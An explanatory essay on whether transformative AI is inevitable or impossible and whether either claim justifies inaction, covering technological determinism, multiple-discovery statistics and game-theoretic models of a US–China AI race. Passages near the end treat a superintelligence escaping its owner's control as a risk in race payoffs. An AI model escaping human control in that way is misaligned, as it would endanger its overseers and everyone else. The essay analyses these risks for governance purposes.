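# Arguments that transformative AI is inevitable or impossible, and whether either is a reason to do nothing

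## What is said to be inevitable or impossible, and what is said to follow

Some people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to remake society will arrive whatever anyone does, while others hold that nobody can ever build it. In the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance faster: "This engine cannot be stopped." Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that a machine with the intelligence of a human being is "for mathematical reasons impossible".

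Either claim can be used to argue for doing nothing. If transformative AI cannot be stopped, laws meant to slow it are pointless. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds this reasoning in Senator Richard Blumenthal, who took the technology to be inevitable and concluded that attempts to pause or curb it were unfeasible. The study also quotes Michael Rothschild, who thought capitalism inevitable and called taking sides about a natural phenomenon "a waste of time and mental energy". If transformative AI is impossible, nobody needs to prevent it or prepare for it, as the subtitle of Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, suggests.

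The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler called the supremacy of machines "simply a question of time" in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper (passage reprinted in The Marginalian, 2022). He still ended the letter by prescribing a way to avoid that outcome.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and society are as large as those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it thinks as humans do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since millions of systems no smarter than a competent office worker might transform an economy. A superintelligence might also transform nothing, at least for a while, if its makers kept it in a sealed laboratory.

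Much of the literature uses another term, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use it to mean AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, and they admit that they have no very precise definition in mind. The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a Common Dreams news report of November 2026, includes self-improvement in the meaning, and mentions that President Trump now uses the word for every kind of AI.

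Whether two people disagree can depend on which term they use. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij calls the pursuit of AGI "a fool's errand". As an example of what machines will lack, she gives people's ability to draw effortlessly in conversation on something they heard half a lifetime ago. Even if she is right, AI that lacked this ability but changed the economy as much as steam power did would still be transformative AI, and her argument does not rule that out.

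Forecasts are also weaker than either claim. An AI outcome is inevitable if it will come about *whatever people choose*, and impossible if nobody can reach it whatever people choose, which is a stronger claim than that it probably won't happen. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving," but according to Common Dreams, Wang went on to urge the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Wang was describing where the present path leads.

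### Whether, when, by whom and with what result

"AI is inevitable" may mean that someone will build it. It may also be a claim about when it will be built, by whom and in what form, or about how it will affect people. Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the others.

Fisher and Severini credit the science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge with the first published assertion, in 1983, that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, meaning roughly a point at which technical progress goes beyond human affairs as we know them. Vinge's claim was only about *whether* this would happen. He thought that nobody could yet predict the process behind it, and that the process was "not important" anyway. At the opposite extreme, philosophers such as John Searle doubted that anything but a living brain could have real intelligence, which is also a claim about *whether*.

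People who are certain that transformative AI will arrive often concede that when it arrives is a separate question. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the automation of all work is inevitable, but grant that bans and barriers can delay it.

The same essay also claims that the *form* of AI that wins will replace workers and not merely assist them. Lovely reports a common reply inside AI companies about *who* builds AGI: if they do not, someone less responsible will. People who give this reply assume that AGI will be built but that who builds it is still undecided. They also assume that who builds it matters, since otherwise they would have no reason to want the responsible people in front.

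Someone can be certain that superintelligence is coming and still think its *result* is undecided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, leaves open whether the consequences would be good or bad, and suggests that this may depend on the initial conditions people create, above all on the goals they design into the system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says, for example, that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up sharply. Claims about the result can also be absolute. Some people think that superintelligence is avoidable but that, if built, it would end in disaster whatever its builders did.

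### How strong is "cannot"?

People say "cannot" for several reasons, and some of those reasons are much harder to remove than others.

The strictest claims of impossibility are logical. Landgrebe and Smith's is one of these, because no budget or change of government alters mathematics. The next strictest are physical claims, in which the laws of nature or the planet's resources set the limit. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, reasons from "the physical reality of computation". Van Rooij's co-author Olivia Guest makes a partly physical argument that natural resources would run out long before machine learning came close to human cognition. Some claims of inevitability are also physical. Lovely writes that effective accelerationists derive the coming of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics. Fisher and Severini recount that the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a law of accelerating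 progress from microchips back to the Big Bang and calls the fusion of human and machine intelligence our "destiny".

Economic arguments that AI cannot be stopped, or cannot be built, rest on costs and incentives. *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports a May 2023 post in which OpenAI's leaders argued that the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing, so stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. There is also an economic case for impossibility. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that continued for long enough, a physically possible machine might cost more than anyone would pay.

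The weakest grade of claim holds only under present policy or present methods. Brake, in *The Best Resistance is a Demonstrated Alternative*, uses "weak inevitability" for a future that is highly likely so long as the dominant forces in the current system stay in place, and thinks most claims of strong inevitability are really of this kind. Impossibility can also be conditional. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. If Congress passed it and other countries did the same, superintelligence might be out of reach, but only until somebody repealed or broke the law. Likewise, an obstacle in today's training methods would hold only until researchers found another method.

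A writer can easily argue for a weak grade of inevitability and then conclude as if they had shown a strong one. OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would be risky and "difficult to stop", but the headline of Cuthbertson's report says "impossible to stop". In *Cant Stop*, oblinger makes a similar move more deliberately. He or she grants that one can invent dozens of ways to prevent AGI, but argues that it is still unstoppable "for practical purposes", just as a person controls every single breath and yet cannot stop breathing for as long as they like. Control from moment to moment indeed need not add up to control over a long period. But a reflex forces the next breath, so the comparison holds only if something in society similarly forces AI development to continue. The usual candidate is competition between companies and between states.

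### Inevitable by when?

The software writer Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects to calling an outcome inevitable without giving a date. Such a claim covers the whole future of humanity, and nearly anything will happen in that time. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti rejects the step from "machines will probably dominate in a million years" to "so we should build superintelligence today", which he compares to reasoning that, since one will die someday, it may as well be today.

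Borretti repairs the claim by adding a time limit. An outcome is "n-inevitable" if it is inevitable within n years, so a person might say AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. To state this exactly, let *T(a)* be the number of years until the outcome arrives if people take course of action *a*. The outcome is n-inevitable when *T(a)* ≤ *n* for every course open to them. The undated claim requires only that *T(a)* be finite for every course.

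In an invented example, an all-out race would bring superintelligence in 10 years, a strict international ban would bring it in 60, and no other course would take longer. Superintelligence is then 60-inevitable but not 10-inevitable. Someone who says it will come eventually is right, but its arrival could still vary by fifty years depending on what people do. Borretti denies that AGI is 5-inevitable or superintelligence 10-inevitable, chiefly because frontier AI (the most capable models of the day, and the companies that build them) depends on so few companies and so much money.

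Leaving out the date makes a claim of impossibility as strong as it can be, because "it will never happen" rules out every date. The same omission makes a claim of inevitability as weak as it can be, since any date would make "it will happen eventually" true. A sceptic who means that superintelligence is out of reach for twenty years has a far easier case to make than one who means forever, and gives a different reason for ignoring it.

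A prediction that gives a date can also be proved wrong. Fisher and Severini note that the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but it did not. Predictions of a ceiling have failed too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, though he offered the figure only as a rough notion. In the United States, it has since passed 90%.

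### Determinism and fatalism

A pan of milk is heating on a stove. The cook looks up, sees it rising and turns down the gas.

Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix every event, including human choices. Suppose a cook looks up, sees milk about to boil over, and turns down the gas. If determinism is true, causes from long before dinner settled that the cook would do this, but the milk still stays in the pan because the cook did it. Fatalism is the view that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone chooses. A fatalist about the milk has to believe that it will boil over whether the cook turns the gas down or up.

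Fatalism is silly about milk but correct about some things. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever the cook does, and Borretti counts the sunrise among the things that are inevitable. Someone who calls superintelligence inevitable is claiming that it, like the sunrise, will come whatever people do. To support that claim, they have to show that the outcome stays the same when people's choices vary. Arguing that the past has already settled the future does not show this, because the past may settle it partly through people's choices.

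Writers on AI often treat a predetermined outcome as one that people's decisions cannot affect. Brake, for example, describes strong inevitability as the belief that there is nothing to do but wait, since the present state of things predetermines the outcome. But the present state of things includes people who are about to make decisions, and the outcome may depend on those decisions. Fisher and Severini describe such a case. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

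### The fatalist inference

The fatalist inference is the step from the claim that transformative AI is inevitable, or the claim that it is impossible, to the conclusion that action is pointless.

From inevitability:

1. The AI outcome will come about whatever people choose.
2. If an outcome will come about whatever people choose, no action can prevent it and none is needed to bring it about.
3. Action concerning an outcome has a point only if it can prevent the outcome or is needed to bring it about.
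4. So action concerning the AI outcome has no point.

From impossibility:

5. The AI outcome cannot come about, whatever people choose.
6. If an outcome cannot come about, no action can bring it about and none is needed to prevent it.
7. Action concerning an outcome has a point only if it can bring the outcome about or is needed to prevent it.
8. So action concerning the AI outcome has no point.

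Evidence about technology bears on lines 1 and 5. Neither line is definite until someone specifies which outcome, on what grounds and by what date. Someone also has to specify how many people "whatever people choose" covers, since one engineer resigning might change nothing, while all of them resigning would change a great deal. Lines 2 and 6 mostly spell out what "inevitable" and "impossible" mean.

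Lines 3 and 7 are not specific to AI, and many people who accept something close to line 1 or line 5 act as if line 3 or line 7 were false. OpenAI's leaders thought superintelligence would be very hard to stop and concluded, "So we have to get it right". Barnett and colleagues think full automation is certain and want to hasten it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, wrote that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming", but in the same post she described the people who control the software as a danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) documents a similar range of conclusions among rival camps that all treat AI's course as predetermined: those who fear extinction call for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile. Only those scholars follow the schema's reasoning. Whether the others are justified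 in departing from it is a question about choice in general, a version of which was known in antiquity as the idle argument.

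## The case that technology follows a fixed course

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that human decisions hardly alter. If it is true of technology in general, it is presumably true of AI. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the company Mechanize to automate the whole economy, make a bold recent case for it in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled what humanity will invent, and roughly in what order and how.

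### Inventions depend on earlier inventions

Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before someone could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions form a "tech tree", as in strategy games where each discovery unlocks others, and that people discover this tree rather than design it.

The magazine Asterisk describes an attempt to draw such a tree for real history, covering more than 1,550 technologies from stone tools to robotaxis. Its maker confirms that technologies do depend on one another, through links that run one way and never loop back. But this fixes only part of the order. A technology must come after those it needs, while two that don't need each other can arrive in either order. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Barnett and colleagues, gives the example of arrows and shields. Nobody needs bigger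 arrows to build bigger shields, and likewise nothing in principle forces cyberattack tools to arrive before cyberdefence tools.

Some links in the tree are also accidents. The revolving mechanism of the Colt handgun inspired the camera that the astronomer Pierre Janssen used to photograph Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera. But people might have arrived at the movie camera without revolvers. The tree's maker warns that one cannot work out the next big technology from it.

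### Several people invent the same thing

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design the same day. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues take such coincidences as evidence that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, regardless of who is alive to invent it.

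In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention. In 1961 Robert Merton counted 261. Merton also argued from lost work, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton proposed that *all* discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones that need explaining are those with only one discoverer.

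Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues mostly discuss the knowledge and tools. Investigators' attention may follow from social needs, as Merton thought it often did, but governments and funders can also redirect it.

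A list of famous coincidences cannot show how common they are, so Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for rival inventors. For 105, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt at one. For 72, there were several successes or near-successes. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but admits that independence is often hard to establish.

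Independent discovery is much rarer in ordinary research. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews several attempts to measure duplication across whole fields and estimates that it occurs in about 2 to 3% of scientific papers. One of the better measurements comes from structural biology, where laboratories deposit their protein models confidentially before they publish. More than one team was working independently on 2.9% of proteins. Clancy then considers a scientist who drops a project. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2 to 3% each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54 to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

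The two results fit together if important problems attract more people, and Clancy finds good evidence that they do. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the probability that it is still undiscovered after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust while the branches and twigs are not, and that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees in advance. But thousands of people are trying to build superintelligence because they expect it to matter, so on this evidence losing any one inventor should make little difference to whether it arrives.

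### What a count of multiples can show

The technology writer Kelly (2010) thinks that a replay of history would produce much the same sequence of inventions, and he cites the psychologist Dean Simonton in support. Simonton worked from Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and is known for modelling multiple discovery as a matter of chance. His simple model supports determinism less than the catalogue seems to.

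Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery during some period. The number who make it then roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the probability that exactly k people make a given one is

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

The table gives results for four values of μ. A value of 0.8 is a useful illustration because it yields a substantial number of multiples.

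| Mean (μ) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Several make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 36% | 19% | 35% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 32% | 48% | 60% |
| 3.2 | 4% | 13% | 83% | 86% |

A historian can list only discoveries that somebody made. If possible discoveries were made an average of 0.8 times each during a period, more than a third of the entries on that list would be multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person. Those would fill a long catalogue, yet 45% of the discoveries that people could have made in the period would be missing from the list. For discovery to be close to certain within the period, nearly all known discoveries would have to be multiples.

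Potter's inventions fall well short of that. Potter does not fit this model to his data, but his 72 cases out of 190 correspond to a mean of about 0.9, and his looser count of 105 to a mean of about 1.4. On those figures, between a quarter and two-fifths of comparable inventions went unmade in the period when they were first possible. This estimate is rough. Rivals often give up when they hear that someone has succeeded, which hides multiples and makes the estimate of missed inventions too high. But the calculation also treats every problem as equally popular, and neglected problems must fare worse than average.

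The same table also partly supports determinists. Each row has twice the mean of the row above, and waiting twice as long doubles the mean. If people keep trying at the same rate, a discovery that has a 45% chance of being missed in one period has only a 4% chance of being missed in four. The model therefore makes discovery nearly certain eventually, but it doesn't fix the date. The mean also rises and falls in proportion to the number of people at work. In a crowded field, though, it may be so high that the discovery would remain nearly certain even if half of the researchers left.

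### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies face. They point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They compare this with evolution, in which vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved camera-like eyes.

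They also count the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made. Drago objects that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles, but had no carts to use on them. The usual explanation is that there were no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the bureaucratic state either.

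One reply to the example of the Aztecs, who had no carts, is that a cart saves little work without a strong animal to pull it, so the incentive to build one was weak. Another is that Mesoamericans discovered the wheel but failed to use it. This concedes a lot, because AI counts as transformative only by its effects, and an unused invention has hardly any. The best reply is probably that none of the Aztecs' neighbours had carts either. In a connected world, one society's successful use of a technology puts pressure on its rivals to adopt it, whereas isolated societies converge only if each gets there alone. A determinist about AI can therefore accept that the wheel wasn't inevitable without weakening their case much. But their argument then depends on competition, and the parallels between Aztecs and Spaniards no longer add much to it.

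Modern science offers a cleaner test than Mexico does, because wars have split a research community that began with shared knowledge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. The work of Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged for decades during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and had asked every American who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy cautions that it is unclear whether reunion transformed mathematics as a whole, since both sides may have found the most important results separately or heard of them.

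### Everything possible, eventually

Drago expects determinists to answer that the Aztecs only needed more time, and objects that nothing could refute a claim that allows so much time. Bostrom (2009) had already given the most careful version of that claim in *The Future of Humanity*, where he called it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

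The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. If one route to a capability is neglected, people may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. On this view, funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do. A permanent ban on one technology would therefore be hard to sustain while the rest of science carries on, because the banned project would keep getting easier.

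Bostrom points out that the conjecture could still be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even if science continued. Neither possibility is absurd, so the conjecture is a substantive claim. But Drago is right that no observation up to any given date could refute it, which is true of any claim of inevitability that gives no date.

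The conjecture applies only if technological development continues, and humanity could in principle stop it. So it falls just short of the claim that a capability will come whatever people choose. It also doesn't imply that anyone will use a capability once it exists. Bostrom thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and institutions around them, individual choices and chance. He allows that if history were rerun, there might be no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions.

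### Technologies with an overwhelming advantage

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that some technologies have been resisted effectively, so they claim only that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. Governments could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, they write, but nuclear weapons had no substitute. They exclude human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage.

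Drago sees this as a second reason the thesis is impossible to refute. If people develop a technology despite resistance, its advantage must have been decisive, and if they do not, it must not have been. The objection is not fatal, because one can estimate beforehand how much a technology would save or earn for its first adopters, and how soon. The remark about cloning is an attempt at this, since a clone takes as long as anyone else to grow up. To make the thesis testable, its defenders would have to say how large an advantage counts as overwhelming and how many years of successful restraint would prove them wrong. Barnett and colleagues do neither, although they say that a single generation without cloning is too short to tell us much.

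The earlier steps also give the narrower claim little of the support they were meant to give it. Nobody was trying to stop Bell, Hall or Héroult. Their cases are good evidence that one inventor can replace another when many people are free to try, but they are not evidence about what happens when one government, or most governments, try to prevent the invention. That evidence has to come from technologies that somebody did try to hold back, such as nuclear weapons and strong encryption.

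### Full automation, and the choice to hasten or wait

Barnett and colleagues think AI is the clearest case of an overwhelming advantage. They argue that because machines can in principle perform any task, a country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. To argue that AI will replace workers rather than merely assist them, they use the example of cleaning rooms. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so human time limits how many rooms get cleaned. But a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. They apply the same reasoning to virtually every job and conclude that virtually all of them will eventually be automated.

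The example shows why a buyer might prefer the robot if it works well and costs less than the person with the vacuum cleaner, but it is harder to extend that reasoning to the whole economy. Full automation is the use of many inventions across thousands of occupations, rather than a single invention like the telephone. Some of those occupations are subject to licensing or liability law, and some have customers who would rather deal with a person. Evidence about how inventions arise is little help in predicting how completely people will use them, as the Maya roads illustrate. Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive for a long time if enough talent and money went into them.

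Barnett and colleagues argue that because full automation is inevitable, we can only choose whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. Their own stream metaphor allows a third option, delay. They argue that delay would be a mistake because automation will bring medical cures and great wealth, but that argument matters only if someone could cause a delay. Even on their premises, then, people still have to decide when full automation should come. Whether "others will do it anyway" excuses a person who joins in is a separate question.

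Drago finds it telling that the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. He observes that Marx called the revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and argues that anyone who truly believed a cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. This objection is weaker than his others, because a person can be sure that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner. Drago makes the fatalist inference himself when he treats certainty about the outcome as a reason to stop working.

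### Could humanity learn to steer?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a different objection to determinism. Even if Barnett and colleagues describe the historical record correctly, it is the record of a humanity divided among rival states and firms and barely able to act together. Kulveit objects that they overlook the possibility that large-scale agency might change. A civilisation that could form intentions and carry them out could choose its path through the tech tree, and Kulveit thinks this ability tends to grow over the long term.

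A determinist can answer that this is a hope about institutions that do not exist yet, while the incentives to build AI exist now. Kulveit partly agrees, describing a race between people who build the means of coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless. Coordination might lose that race, but his objection still weakens the claim that the course is already fixed, because past technology can be evidence about the future only if the conditions that produced it persist. If inventions were unstoppable because nobody could coordinate, better coordination would remove the reason to think the next one is unstoppable too. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon coordination could improve.

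### Order, timing and form

"Roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" combines three claims that deserve very different amounts of confidence. The determinists are right about *order* wherever one invention needs another. For example, no one could have trained a large language model before there were computers. But the tree does not fix the order of technologies that don't depend on each other, such as Drago's arrows and shields.

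The timing of inventions varied enormously in the past. Blown glass appeared about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass, according to Asterisk, is an Italian painting of 1338. Drago mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that tracked the heavens and had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. More recent inventions have appeared sooner after becoming possible. In *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter had the AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. By its estimates, 90% appeared within 50 years of when they would have been straightforward. Thirty appeared more than a century after they became plausible, and 29 of those date from before 1900. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within 10 years of becoming straightforward.

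Potter warns that these dates are an AI's best guesses. The list also leaves out anything that people could have built but never did, so it cannot show that people take every opportunity. With those cautions, it supports the view that a modern society exploits a visible opportunity within decades and often within years. As an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed by about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But they infer the first date from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which depended on people's decisions to buy chips. Drago thinks other decisions brought AI forward by decades, including the donations used to found OpenAI and Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His evidence is that experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. This does not show how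 long AI would have taken without those decisions, though it is hard to believe they made no difference.

The case for a fixed *form* is the weakest. Scribes wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, and Barnett and colleagues treat these as local variations on one invention. Potter counts the steam turbine as a multiple, although Charles Parsons and Gustav de Laval built different types. Counting two inventions as the same means ignoring some of their differences, so a tally of multiples cannot show that those differences were inevitable. This hardly matters for writing materials, but for AI the details might include how easily people can inspect or correct a system, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Barnett and colleagues consider that last detail settled because, they argue, firms and countries that choose otherwise will lose to those that do not.

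## The case that competition leaves no one free to stop

The argument from competition depends only on there being rivals who can each build a technology and who fear what happens if another builds it first. They might build it even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. So the argument could hold for AI even if no law of history made the wheel or the telephone inevitable.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company does not build it, he argued, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would continue,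 because the technology is so valuable and nobody can make them stop.

### What Amodei's argument rests on

A simple recipe for AI is no use without advanced chips, which are scarce. Amodei relies on this scarcity when he proposes denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. If that would work, the recipe's simplicity suggests that secrecy will fail, but not that AI is beyond anyone's control.

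The point about other companies holds for one company acting alone. A law binding them all would answer it, and Amodei agrees that a common legal framework could handle the race inside the democracies. But he worries that such laws will not pass, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and American policymakers have largely rejected even mild proposals. That obstacle is real, but it comes from money and lobbying and would exist without any foreign rival.

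So the claim that nobody can stop rests mainly on authoritarian states, in practice China. Amodei has kept this part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, but held that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead.

### Two games

Whether rivals are trapped depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs to either country for two versions of this choice, where higher numbers are better.

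| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It pauses alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Racing is therefore better by 1 however likely the rival is to pause, and even a country that fully trusts its rival to pause has no reason to pause itself. Both countries race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both paused.

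*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the nuclear arms race this way. Building the weapons costs a country 1, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from the other. A country therefore gets 1 if it alone builds them, 0 if neither does, −1 if both do, and −2 if only the other does, which is the same order as in the table.

The assurance game swaps the top two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and keeps the rest. Racing is now worth 2 + p on average and pausing 1 + 3p, so pausing is better whenever p is more than one half. If both countries expect a pause, they pause, and if both expect a race, they race. In either case, neither gains by switching alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and think it describes the contest for superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

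The figure of one half comes from these particular payoffs. In any assurance game, a country should pause if p is greater than

(both race − pause alone) / [(both race − pause alone) + (both pause − race alone)]

Katzke and Futerman value a shared pause at 10, racing alone at 2, a shared race at 1 and pausing alone at 0. (This reads their table as giving the 2 to the racer, as their definition of the game requires.) With these values, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival also pauses is above one in nine. This threshold falls as the gap in value between a shared pause and a shared race widens, so they conclude that checks on a rival could be far from perfect and still be enough.

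The threshold depends on how much better a shared pause is than racing alone, not on how much better it is than a shared race. If a shared pause were worth 100 and racing alone 99, with the other payoffs left at 2 and 1, a shared race would be disastrous compared with a shared pause, but the threshold would still be one half.

### Danger and the size of the prize

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, was early to point out that people who describe an AI arms race have assumed one particular game. In Grace's version, a player loses 1 unit by building AI, and a player who builds it alone takes 10 from the other. But if anybody builds it, Grace assumes a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 instead. Building alone then brings −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 each player gets if nobody builds. If the other player builds, building brings −6 on average and holding back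 brings −10. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, as in the assurance game.

These payoffs depend on the chance of disaster, d. Building while the rival holds back yields 9 − 20d, which is better than the 0 from holding back too as long as d is below 45%. Building when the rival also builds yields −1 − 10d, which is better than the −10 from holding back alone as long as d is below 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 45% and an assurance game when d is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody has any reason to build. Grace compares that situation to eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids without a treaty.

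Many people who worry about AI would put the danger well below 45%, which favours racing if building alone wins 10 units. But the result depends just as much on the size of the prize. If building alone won only 2 units, the assurance game would begin at a danger of about 8%. Grace admits that the numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, a person who says that rivals are bound to race is making a claim about both the danger and the prize.

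*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump making the strongest possible claim about the prize: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to people who race for this reason. They argue that the danger grows with the prize, because superintelligence would be decisive only if it could overpower a nuclear-armed state. A system that strong would also be a mortal threat to its owner if the owner lost control of it, and a rival who saw it coming might attack the data centres before it was finished.

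That doesn't mean it grows enough, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is still rational. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China stays in control. So it builds one, swapping a 20% chance of the worst outcome for a 10% chance. For humanity as a whole the swap may be a poor one, since people could survive Chinese dominance. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would make holding back the better choice for the United States too.

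### Checking on a rival, and being ahead

Such an agreement depends on verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping its word. Good verification could turn even the prisoner's dilemma in the table into an assurance game. Suppose a country has probability q of noticing its rival's cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms. A country that cheats then gets 2 if it is caught in time and 4 if it is not, or 4 − 2q on average. If q is more than one half, that average is less than the 3 each country gets from a shared pause.

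Katzke and Futerman think other countries could probably detect a superintelligence project, because at present it would need enormous data centres that can be observed from outside without revealing many military secrets. They concede that detection would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Companies also often use the same kind of data centre to train models and to serve customers, so observers who find one can't tell whether a country is racing or merely able to.

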